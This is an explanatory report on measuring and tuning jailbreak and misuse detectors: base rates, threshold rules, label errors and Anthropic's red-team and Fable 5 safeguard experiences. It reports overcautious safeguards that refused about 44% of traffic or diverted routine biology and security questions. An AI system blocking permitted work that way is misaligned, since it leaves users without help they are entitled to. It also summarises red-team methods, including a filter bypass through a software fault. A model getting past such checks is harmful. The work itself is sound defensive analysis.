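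The badly placed threshold also inflated recall. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold but flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered the false-positive rate to 5.4% and recall to 57.0%. Someone who had seen only the curated test would have expected 5% false alarms and 96.5% recall, but no threshold achieves both on real prompts.

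False-alarm rates also changed between validation and test data for a detector of text and image attacks. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of the more than 15,000 harmless examples in their validation data. On separate test data, the version built on Google's Gemma 3 flagged 6% of harmless text but no harmless images, and the version built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of harmless images. An operator therefore could not correct for the change by assuming that false alarms always rise by the same factor.

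Input length also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and one common design flagged too many long harmless inputs. The researchers therefore measured false alarms separately on ordinary prompts, difficult harmless prompts, multi-turn conversations and long inputs from random traffic. They also chose the threshold using different kinds of data from those in the test sets, so that the reported error rates would include some of the drift an operator should expect.

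The choice of harmless examples alone can change a false-positive rate more than tenfold. With the same classifiers, Sharma and colleagues measured a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a detector's verdicts on the responses of two models. These are averages over five datasets, four of which consist of maths, programming or science questions. Few such questions come close to prohibited content, so the detector would probably have a higher false-positive rate on general chatbot traffic.

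Tests made up of deliberately difficult harmless prompts overstate how often a detector blocks ordinary traffic, as the hard subset of OR-Bench did for refusals. In the agent study, the detector with 7.6% precision at a 2% base rate would have had 11.7% precision if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary, and 3.9% if they had all been difficult. A precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless examples used to measure it.

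Test sets are also often too small to confirm the low false-positive rates needed when harm is rare. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, yet its true false-positive rate could have been as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, its precision would be only 77% if 2% of sessions were harmful. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

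Real traffic can also be easier than the test data. For three of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the main detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. These systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. Because the error can run in either direction, an operator has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

### Uneven recall across attack types

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real prompts, false alarms came close to the budget, but recall varied widely between attack families. On Llama 3, MTK caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another, although it ranked the second family well, with an AUROC of 0.918. In 11 of the 16 pairings of four internal detectors with four models, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on at least one family of 50 or more prompts but caught less than a fifth of that family at the 5% budget.

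In some cases, attack scores clustered just below the threshold. On Llama 2, recall on one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A single recall figure for that family could therefore give an operator far too much or far too little confidence.

MTK's stored examples also affect which attacks it catches. The researchers replaced 200 of its malicious examples with ones resembling an attack family it was missing. On Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. When the researchers swapped in ordinary malicious examples on Llama 3, recall hardly changed, so the effect came from the type of example.

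Random choices also affected the scores. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's stored examples but kept the same test prompts, recall on one family with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also reran the whole evaluation with about 50 random seeds, and the seeds in MTK's published code gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They do not speculate about why, but a score from one published run may be close to the best the method can do.

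These results probably overstate the detectors' performance in one respect, since the attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detector. The study is also only a rough guide because the models are small and old, some of the detectors had to be adapted to models they were not designed for, and a 1% rate on 500 harmless test prompts is only five false alarms.

### Detectors that learn to recognise the dataset

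A detector can also score well because it has learned which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets covering jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden instructions in documents and ordinary prompts. In the usual test, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on the missing one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For a small Qwen model, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

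Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so any feature that identified the source also gave away the label. Such features were easy to find, as a separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts and 17.4% of a collection of company emails when it had seen neither in training. Results also depended on the underlying model, with recall on one dataset of attacks on agents at 98.9% for Llama 3.1 and 0% for the small Qwen model. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Testing on left-out datasets only approximates deployment, because the result depends on how closely those datasets resemble an operator's traffic.

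Some of these shortcuts are crude. In the synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used for training, the strongest sign of an unhijacked session was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions and fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. A simple classifier that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on that benchmark but 0.52, about chance, on a second one. A general language model told to look for suspicious actions, with no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on the second. This suggests that the task was feasible and the training data caused the classifier's failure. But even the language model's precision would be only 9.6% if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions.

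A benchmark's score can also leave out a known fault. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a 2025 benchmark of detectors on the market. Some flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed dangerous questions in plain words. Recall on disguised harmful prompts and recall on plain ones each make up a quarter of the BELLS score, and false alarms on plain harmless prompts determine the other half. The designers excluded harmless prompts in jailbreak templates because they considered them ambiguous, so a detector loses no points for blocking the hot chocolate request.

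### Errors in the labels

Researchers often measure how well a defence works with an automated evaluator, a program that judges whether each attack succeeded. The evaluator's mistakes can be large enough to obscure the result. Mu ran six common evaluators on two sets of answers that people had already judged. The best, JADES, counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other.

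Rare successes cause the same trouble here as rare harm does in live traffic. Suppose a defence lets 1% of attacks succeed. An evaluator recognises 95% of those successes (an invented figure) and miscounts 5.8% of the failures. The measured success rate is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.058 = 6.7%

which is almost seven times the true rate. A defence five times as good, with a true rate of 0.2%, would come out at 6.0%. The evaluator's own errors would hide nearly all of the improvement.

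The human reference judgements are imperfect too. Three annotators labelled each answer in one of Mu's datasets, and their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect. Each dataset also came from a team that had built one of the six evaluators, so its definition of success may favour that evaluator. JADES did best on both datasets, including the one from a rival team, which makes its lead more convincing.

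Labels can also count harmless outputs as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed by hand 40 answers that the HarmBench evaluator had judged harmful, and only three met their stricter test of being practically useful for causing harm. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. But even at 20%, four out of five answers judged harmful would be of no practical use to an attacker. If a benchmark uses such labels to grade an output detector, every useless answer that the detector correctly lets through counts as a miss.

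Label errors in the harmless examples matter most at very low false-positive rates. If 0.1% of a "harmless" set is harmful, a perfect detector appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The harmless labels in WildChat come from software, and the SingProbe report calls its own rates "apparent" because they may slightly overstate the true ones. TRACE labels prompts and answers by a majority vote of three language models, so a guard model that makes the same mistakes as those three will score higher than it should.

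### What operators can measure on live traffic

Recall is the hardest figure to measure on real traffic, because it depends on how many harmful exchanges the detector missed. In the invented million exchanges, the detector lets through about 998,900, of which five are harmful. Reviewers sampling unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one miss. If they mistook one harmless exchange in 1,000 for a harmful one, they would also report about 200 false misses. Reading only the exchanges that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it finds only the misses that the detector almost caught.

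Precision is much easier to estimate than recall, since reviewers need to read only a sample of the flags. Operators can also estimate an upper limit on the false-positive rate without reading any flags. When harm is rare, the rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic flagged, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of a month of live traffic from December 2025, which it scored without acting on, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, though, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero.

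Operators measure recall on attacks they have paid people to make. Cunningham and colleagues tested their detectors on about 7,000 such exchanges, all from testers whose work was not used in training. With a probe set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A language model judged which answers were harmful, so that figure also includes labelling errors. For detectors that combined two scores, the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the same test data, which tends to overstate performance. But equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

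Another measure is the number of serious jailbreaks that testers find per thousand attempts. They found one in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, and five in 569,000 against the version before it. The fall from about 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand is weak evidence of improvement, because testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time even if the rate had stayed the same. The result also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the earlier version that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

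Companies sometimes publish only how much a rate has changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions the system passed to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests, and presents this as a large reduction in false positives. A looser threshold would also produce fewer fallbacks, but the system would miss more attacks. An outsider would need recall on the same set of attacks before and after the update to tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification.

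## How should the threshold between blocking and allowing be set?

After measuring recall and the false-positive rate at several thresholds, an operator commonly picks one by minimising the expected cost of errors, maximising a combined score called F-beta, or catching as much harm as possible within a false-positive budget. These rules can lead to different choices. In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has three possible settings.

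| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 500 | 13.8% |
| B | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| C | 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from A to B avoids 15 misses and adds about 4,500 false alarms, or 300 per miss avoided. Moving from B to C avoids only four more misses and adds about 45,000 false alarms, or 11,250 per miss avoided.

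### Minimising the expected cost

Suppose an exchange has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of allowing it is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

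If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the operator should block many exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Many classifiers use a threshold of 0.5 by default. The scikit-learn tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes that default as probably not optimal for the task at hand.

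Elkan's version of the formula also accounts for the costs of correct decisions, such as a reviewer's time spent on a correct flag. C_FP then becomes the extra cost of flagging a harmless exchange rather than passing it, and C_FN the extra cost of passing a harmful one rather than flagging it. Only the ratio of the two affects the decision, so an operator doesn't need to estimate either in absolute terms.

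The operator must measure every cost from the same baseline. If a team scores a miss as a loss of 1,000 and a catch as a gain of 1,000 for preventing that harm, it counts the harm twice and sets its threshold at about half the correct value. Elkan found a similar mistake in the costs supplied with a well-known dataset on bank loans.

In the example, the best setting under the rule depends on the cost ratio. The next table shows the total cost of each setting, measured in false alarms.

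| Cost of a miss | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 2,500 | 5,500 | 50,100 | A |
| 1,000 false alarms | 20,500 | 10,000 | 51,000 | B |
| 100,000 false alarms | 2,000,500 | 505,000 | 150,000 | C |

Based on the ratios worked out above, A does the least total harm if one miss is as bad as fewer than 300 false alarms, B if it is as bad as 300 to 11,250, and C if it is as bad as more than 11,250.

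Using the formula on single exchanges is harder, because it needs a calibrated probability. A detector is calibrated if, of all the exchanges it scores at 0.2, 20% really are harmful. Detectors often learn from data in which about half the examples are harmful, and their scores are then far too high for real traffic. Elkan derived a correction for this. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), it is

corrected odds = original odds × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training)

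A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training examples were harmful but only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful in use, the corrected odds are 99 × 1/9,999, so the true probability is about 1%. The 0.1% threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.91. A very low threshold on the true probability can therefore require a high threshold on the detector's raw score.

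The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless exchanges change, not the kinds of exchange within each group. That assumption often fails for jailbreak detectors. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues found that real users' harmless prompts scored higher than curated ones. Elkan recommends a simpler method for classifiers that rank examples well but give poor probabilities, which is to find a good threshold by trial on data. Comparing the total costs of A, B and C does this, since it uses only counts of errors.

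The severity of a mistake also differs between exchanges. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. A jailbreak detector can similarly use a separate threshold for each kind of harm. If missing an insult is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold for insults is 9%. If missing weapons instructions is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the threshold for weapons instructions is 0.001%.

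This rule's weakness is that it adds up errors as if each did the same harm. High recall matters more against attackers who keep retrying, so setting C may be more valuable than its four extra catches suggest. Fifty false alarms also do more harm if they all fall on one chemist than if 50 people each have to rephrase a question.

### Maximising F-beta

F-beta combines precision and recall into one number:

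F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The value of β sets how much more recall matters than precision. With β = 1, they count equally and the formula gives F1. With β = 2, recall counts for more, and with β = 0.5, precision does. The meaning is clearer when the formula uses counts of errors:

F_β = (1 + β²) × catches / ((1 + β²) × catches + β² × misses + false alarms)

In F2, a miss weighs as much as four false alarms. *AlignTree* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector whose developers used F-beta to choose its thresholds for nine protected models. For one model, this method gave 0.59, while the best threshold they tried was 0.6.

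F-beta depends on the base rate because its formula includes precision. Suppose the operator in the example tests settings A, B and C on a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, and then on the service's own traffic.

| Setting | F2 on the balanced benchmark | F2 on the million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| C | 0.982 | 0.010 |

C has the highest F2 on the benchmark, but A has the highest F2 on the traffic. C's 5% false-positive rate produces only 50 false alarms on the benchmark, which hardly affect the score, but 50,000 on the traffic. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should choose B, which doesn't have the highest F2 in either case. On this traffic, B's F-beta score would exceed A's only if β were more than 15, and C's would exceed B's only if β were more than 103.

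*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a real case of the same kind, for a small guard classifier built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. At a threshold of 0.37, recall was 85% and precision was 77%. At 0.15, recall rose to 100% and precision fell to 55%. The published figures imply that half the test examples were harmful and that the false-positive rate rose from 25% to about 83%. F1 is higher at the 0.37 threshold, but F2 is higher at 0.15 (0.86 against 0.83), despite the extra false positives.

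F-beta has another problem even with a realistic test set, because its best threshold depends on the best score the classifier can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. Flagging one more exchange with probability p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so the score improves only if 2p is larger than the current F1. For F-beta in general, the threshold is the best score divided by 1 + β².

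The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how good the detector is, but it should depend on how much harm the errors do. A detector with a best F1 of 0.9 gets a threshold of 0.45, which implies that a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm. A weaker detector with a best F1 of 0.2 gets a threshold of 0.1, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad. The weaker detector therefore blocks more readily, even though the operator's opinion about harm hasn't changed. Lipton and colleagues showed that, in the extreme case, a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

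*A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018) makes the same criticism for the task of matching database records that refer to the same person. It rewrites the F-measure as a weighted sum of precision and recall, and finds that the weights depend on the method being tested. The paper calls this a major conceptual weakness, because the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user.

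### Staying within a false-positive budget

The third rule is to set a false-positive budget and take the highest recall available within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in the 1930s proposed fixing the rate of one kind of error and minimising the other. If the detector outputs a single score, the operator picks the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. In the example, the operator would choose A with a budget of 0.1%, B with 1% and C with 5%.

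Anthropic set the thresholds of its 2025 chemical-weapons detectors in this way. The system had one detector for inputs and another for outputs, so it had two thresholds, and some pairs of thresholds catch more jailbreaks than others at the same overall false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues swept through the possible pairs and kept the one that caught the most attempts in their set of jailbreaks, as long as the whole system stayed within three limits:

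- on conversations of several turns from WildChat, a false-positive rate at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the model without detectors;
- on single-turn prompts from WildChat, a false-positive rate of at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a false-positive rate at most 5 points above that of the model without detectors.

OR-Bench consists of safe prompts that sound dangerous, so the limit on it kept the search from raising recall by blocking everything that sounds alarming. The two limits on added false positives separate the detectors' errors from refusals the model would have made anyway.

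None of the limits covered scientific questions, and false alarms were far more common on graduate-level chemistry than on general traffic. A limit protects only the kinds of traffic that the operator includes in it.

These limits control the false-positive rate but not precision. The false-positive rate depends only on harmless traffic, so it doesn't change when attacks become more or less common. If harmful exchanges in the example rise tenfold, to 1,000 in a million, setting B still has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and raises about 5,000 false alarms, but its precision rises from 1.9% to 16%.

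An operator who instead required a precision of at least 10% would have to keep changing the threshold as the share of harmful exchanges changed. At 100 harmful exchanges per million, only A meets the requirement. At 1,000, B does too, so the operator could switch to B and block ten times as many harmless exchanges just because attackers had become more active. At 50, A's precision falls to 7.4%, and the operator would have to raise the threshold although harmless users were no worse off than before.

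A fixed false-alarm budget can keep the threshold in the wrong place when attacks become more common. If harmful exchanges rise tenfold, moving from A to B adds only 30 false alarms per miss avoided, down from 300. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms should then switch to B, but a fixed budget of 0.1% would keep the detector at A. So it makes sense to review the budget when the rate of attacks changes a lot.

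A budget also does not limit the number of false alarms, which grows with traffic. A rate of 0.5% means 5,000 false alarms in a million exchanges and five million in a billion. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model for a local linguistic context, uses the false-positive rate to measure usefulness because false positives in the field hurt users and raised maintenance costs. Both effects depend partly on how many people are affected.

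A chosen threshold can also produce more false alarms in use than the budget allows, as it did for Azov and colleagues. Their 0.1% budget led to thresholds ranging from 0.06 for images on one model to 0.96 for images on another, so a threshold from one system is no guide to the right one for another. In one setup, no threshold met the budget for text. An operator in that position has to accept more false alarms or find a better detector.

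*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a more reliable way to keep false positives within a set limit, using phishing emails rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how likely each email was to be phishing, and the researchers used validation data to choose a threshold aimed at a 1% false-positive rate. On the test emails, the rate was 4%. Claude used only 11 different scores, so many emails shared each one, and a small change in the threshold could flag a large group at once.

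Their remedy, conformal calibration, uses a separate set of emails known to be legitimate. For each new email, the system counts how many of the n legitimate ones scored at least as high, and computes

(1 + count) / (n + 1)

The method flags a new email if few enough legitimate emails in a calibration set score at least as high. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% false-positive budget, that means at most 19. If new legitimate emails resemble the ones in the set, the chance of flagging one is at most 1%, however the scores are distributed. This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set can still give a rate somewhat above the budget.

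Under a 1% false-positive budget, Claude's false-positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, as its false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%. GPT-4o used only ten different scores, and no threshold set at one of them gave a false-positive rate close to 1%. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised runs of GPT-4o, they got 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. An older classifier with more than 1,000 different scores stayed within the budget without averaging.

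The formula also requires a minimum number of harmless exchanges, 999 for a budget of 0.1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. With fewer, its result can never be small enough for the system to flag anything. The guarantee also weakens if the harmless traffic changes, as a chatbot's often does.

### When nobody knows the costs

A false-positive budget appeals to operators partly because they don't have to say what a miss costs. Many would argue that nobody can say.

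But choosing a threshold implies a cost ratio anyway. An operator who picks B over A treats avoiding one miss as worth at least 300 false alarms and, by not going on to C, treats it as worth less than 11,250. The operator may not have considered either number, but anyone who knows the error rates can calculate them and dispute them.

Rough estimates are often enough to choose a threshold. If one team at the company thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and another thinks it is as bad as 5,000, both should choose B. If their estimates are 100 and 1,000, the first team should choose A and the second B, and they can resolve the disagreement by settling how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

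Suppose, for illustration, that each false alarm costs a user ten cents' worth of time. Choosing B then means that avoiding a miss is worth between $30 and $1,125. If one miss in a million leads to a disaster costing a billion dollars, the average miss costs $1,000 and B is the right choice. If one in 100,000 does, the average miss costs $10,000 and the operator should choose C. The teams can ask experts to estimate that probability and check how far the estimate would have to move to change the setting.

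In some fields, people can estimate the costs from past cases. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001) summarises Elkan's work with Zadrozny on learning both the costs and the probabilities this way. A lender can do this because it finds out which loans failed and how much it lost. Chatbot operators rarely learn what happened after a miss, and the worst outcomes are too rare to estimate from experience, so they will still have to set the cost ratio by judgement.

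Even people who believe that no amount of convenience justifies helping with a weapon have to choose a threshold. Setting C still lets one harmful exchange through, and if the detector scores it below all the rest, the only way to stop it is to block all traffic, which would add about 950,000 false alarms. Few people would accept that for a general chatbot, though some might for a model used only in a high-risk field. It is probably better to set a separate threshold for weapons, so that missed harm and false alarms don't have to be weighed the same way for every topic.

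### Detectors with adjustable strictness

Operators differ in what they will tolerate, so some developers let them adjust the detector. Qwen3Guard offers a simple version of this with its strict and loose modes, which let the operator decide only whether to block text that the model labels controversial.

To find controversial examples, the Qwen Team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained a lenient model with a higher proportion of safe examples and a strict model with a higher proportion of unsafe ones. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked the examples the two models disagreed on as controversial.

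The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a mid-sized guard model trained with this label to one trained without it. On ToxicChat, a dataset with permissive labels, F1 was 71.1 without the label, 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. On the stricter Aegis dataset, it was 86.1 without the label, 75.3 in loose mode and 90.9 in strict mode. On both datasets, the label improved F1 only when the mode matched how strictly the data was labeled, and the other mode did worse than the model trained without the label.

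The report's headline averages use the better mode for each benchmark. Calculated this way, the largest model's average F1 on seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0, but it is about 86 in either mode alone. An operator who can't tell in advance which mode suits the traffic should expect a score closer to 86.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, criticise the two modes as too coarse because the operator has to accept or reject all controversial text together. Their own guard model begins its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", and the system uses the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as a score. The operator can set any threshold from 0 to 1, change it for each request, and choose which categories of harm to check. A company could, for instance, check for leaked data but not for political content.

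The system's suggested thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. By the expected-cost formula, these correspond to a miss being 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, equally bad, and less than half as bad, but only if the scores are calibrated for the operator's traffic. If the scores are instead calibrated for data in which half the examples are harmful, and only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful in use, the same thresholds correspond to a miss being about 23,000, 10,000 and 4,300 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who picks 0.7 as a cautious, precision-first setting could therefore be running a detector that puts great weight on recall.

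Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tuned Qwen3Guard with a continuous threshold by using the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" in its verdict. Wang and Li argue that this can't be done, because Qwen3Guard states its verdict in structured text.

Ding and colleagues' benchmark, FlexBench, tests whether a detector can follow a change of policy. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-answer pairs, which annotators sorted into five tiers from benign to extreme. The strict policy permits only benign items, the moderate policy also permits the low tier, and the loose policy permits everything below the top two tiers. Ding and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose a new threshold for each detector under each policy.

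Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 83.0 under the strict policy, 75.2 under the moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2% from strict to loose. Some of the drop occurs because F1 depends on the base rate of harmful prompts, which is half under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. A detector that flags 83% of harmful prompts and 17% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 83 in the first case and 71 in the second. The base rate can't explain everything, though, because Qwen3Guard's F1 on answers rose from 69.2 to 79.5 as the policy loosened.

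For several of the retuned baselines, the search for a threshold with a high F1 also probably ended at one that blocks everything, which is the flaw that Lipton and colleagues described. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67 when half the items are harmful and 54.55 when 37.5% are. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored exactly 66.67 under the strict policy on both prompts and answers. WildGuard scored exactly 54.55 on answers under the moderate policy, although it scored 77.5 with its own default verdicts.

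A threshold sets the confidence a detector needs to flag something, so changing it is a poor substitute for changing the policy, which defines what counts as harmful. If a detector has learned to put insults and weapons instructions in one "unsafe" class, it may give a blatant insult a higher score than a subtle weapons question. Raising the threshold enough to allow the insult would then allow the weapons question too.

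Ding and colleagues' detector, FlexGuard, instead scores severity from 0 to 100. A strong language model assigned the training scores using a written rubric, and the researchers adjusted them to agree with existing safe and unsafe labels. Operators can use thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies or tune them on a small set of labelled examples. With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard's F1 on prompts was 84.0 under the strict policy and 78.3 under the loose one, a much smaller drop than Qwen3Guard's.

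Some of that advantage may come from FlexGuard's training rubric using the same five tiers as the benchmark. On public benchmarks with fixed labels, its average F1 on prompts was 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode.

The expected-cost rule depends on both how harmful an exchange would be and how likely it is to be harmful. A single severity score doesn't separate the two, so a score of 50 could mean a certain but minor harm or an uncertain but very serious one. An operator who wants to treat those cases differently needs separate estimates of severity and likelihood.

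## What happened when detectors were tuned for recall first?

Anthropic has documented two cases in which it put recall first. One was the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which outside testers attacked before the company published its paper in January 2025. The other is the detectors around Claude Fable 5, a model released to the public on 9 June 2026. Both times the detectors held up well against attack, but they blocked so much harmless traffic that Anthropic began narrowing them.

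### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic chose 405 testers from 800 applicants, told them how the system was built, and asked them to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid a total of $95,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average score of an unrestricted model's answers. For most of the programme, testers could revise a report once after feedback.

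Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reported hours that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the testing (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of that range. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six by combining several reports.

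One report at first seemed to answer everything. The output detector had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the tester. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

The testers' partial successes probably overstate how much help they got. Many high-scoring answers came from softening a question until it was nearly harmless, or from very long replies that happened to contain the expected terms. However, payments did not increase for answers with more than half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so testers had little reason to seek more detailed ones.

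Sharma and colleagues say they put robustness first in both the design and the thresholds of their detectors. This led to a refusal rate of about 44% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which they call impractically high.

It is hard to say how much protection those refusals added, because the testers never attacked the same detectors at a milder setting. The closest comparison comes from replaying a random 10% of the testers' prompts. An unrestricted model gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, and a model with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding the input detector cut the figure to 2%, and using both detectors cut it to 0.5%. A later system with better training data did even better on the same prompts and refused only about 1.74% of traffic.

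In the replay, the successor let fewer attacks through than the prototype while refusing one twenty-fifth as much traffic, which at face value means the prototype's extra refusals were unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative, because the testers had shaped those prompts against the prototype and never had a chance to adapt to its successor. The replay does show that the prototype's 44% refusal rate came partly from immature training data, but it can't show what the successor would have let through after another 3,000 hours of testing.

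### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. At launch, Fable 5's detectors covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real laboratory science. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a report on their abilities and risks, describes a test in which biologists worked with AI specialists and Mythos 5 to protect a crop from an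 engineered disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge outscored all three teams that had it. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Detector misses had become more dangerous, and Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous biology queries from harmless ones. It later illustrated the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It estimated that holding back the whole model until the detector improved would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and people who never ask about biology would have waited too.

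That is a reasonable argument for a fast release, and it is stronger because flagged users still got an answer from Opus 4.8. But the comparison is only between the broad filter and a delay. Anthropic could also have released the model with a moderately broad filter, and it published no estimate of how much risk that would have added.

### Who met the false alarms

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts a conversation with ten fallbacks once and includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users. If 3% of sessions involve biology and all of them fall back, the average could still be below 5% even though a biology student gets the weaker model every time.

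*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to Opus 4.8 the day after the launch, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback as "sometimes comically" broad.

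Anecdotes like these show what kind of mistake occurs but not how often, since people post the absurd cases and ignore the rest. Anthropic did not dispute them, though, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published three days after the launch, that many users had called the safeguards overly broad.

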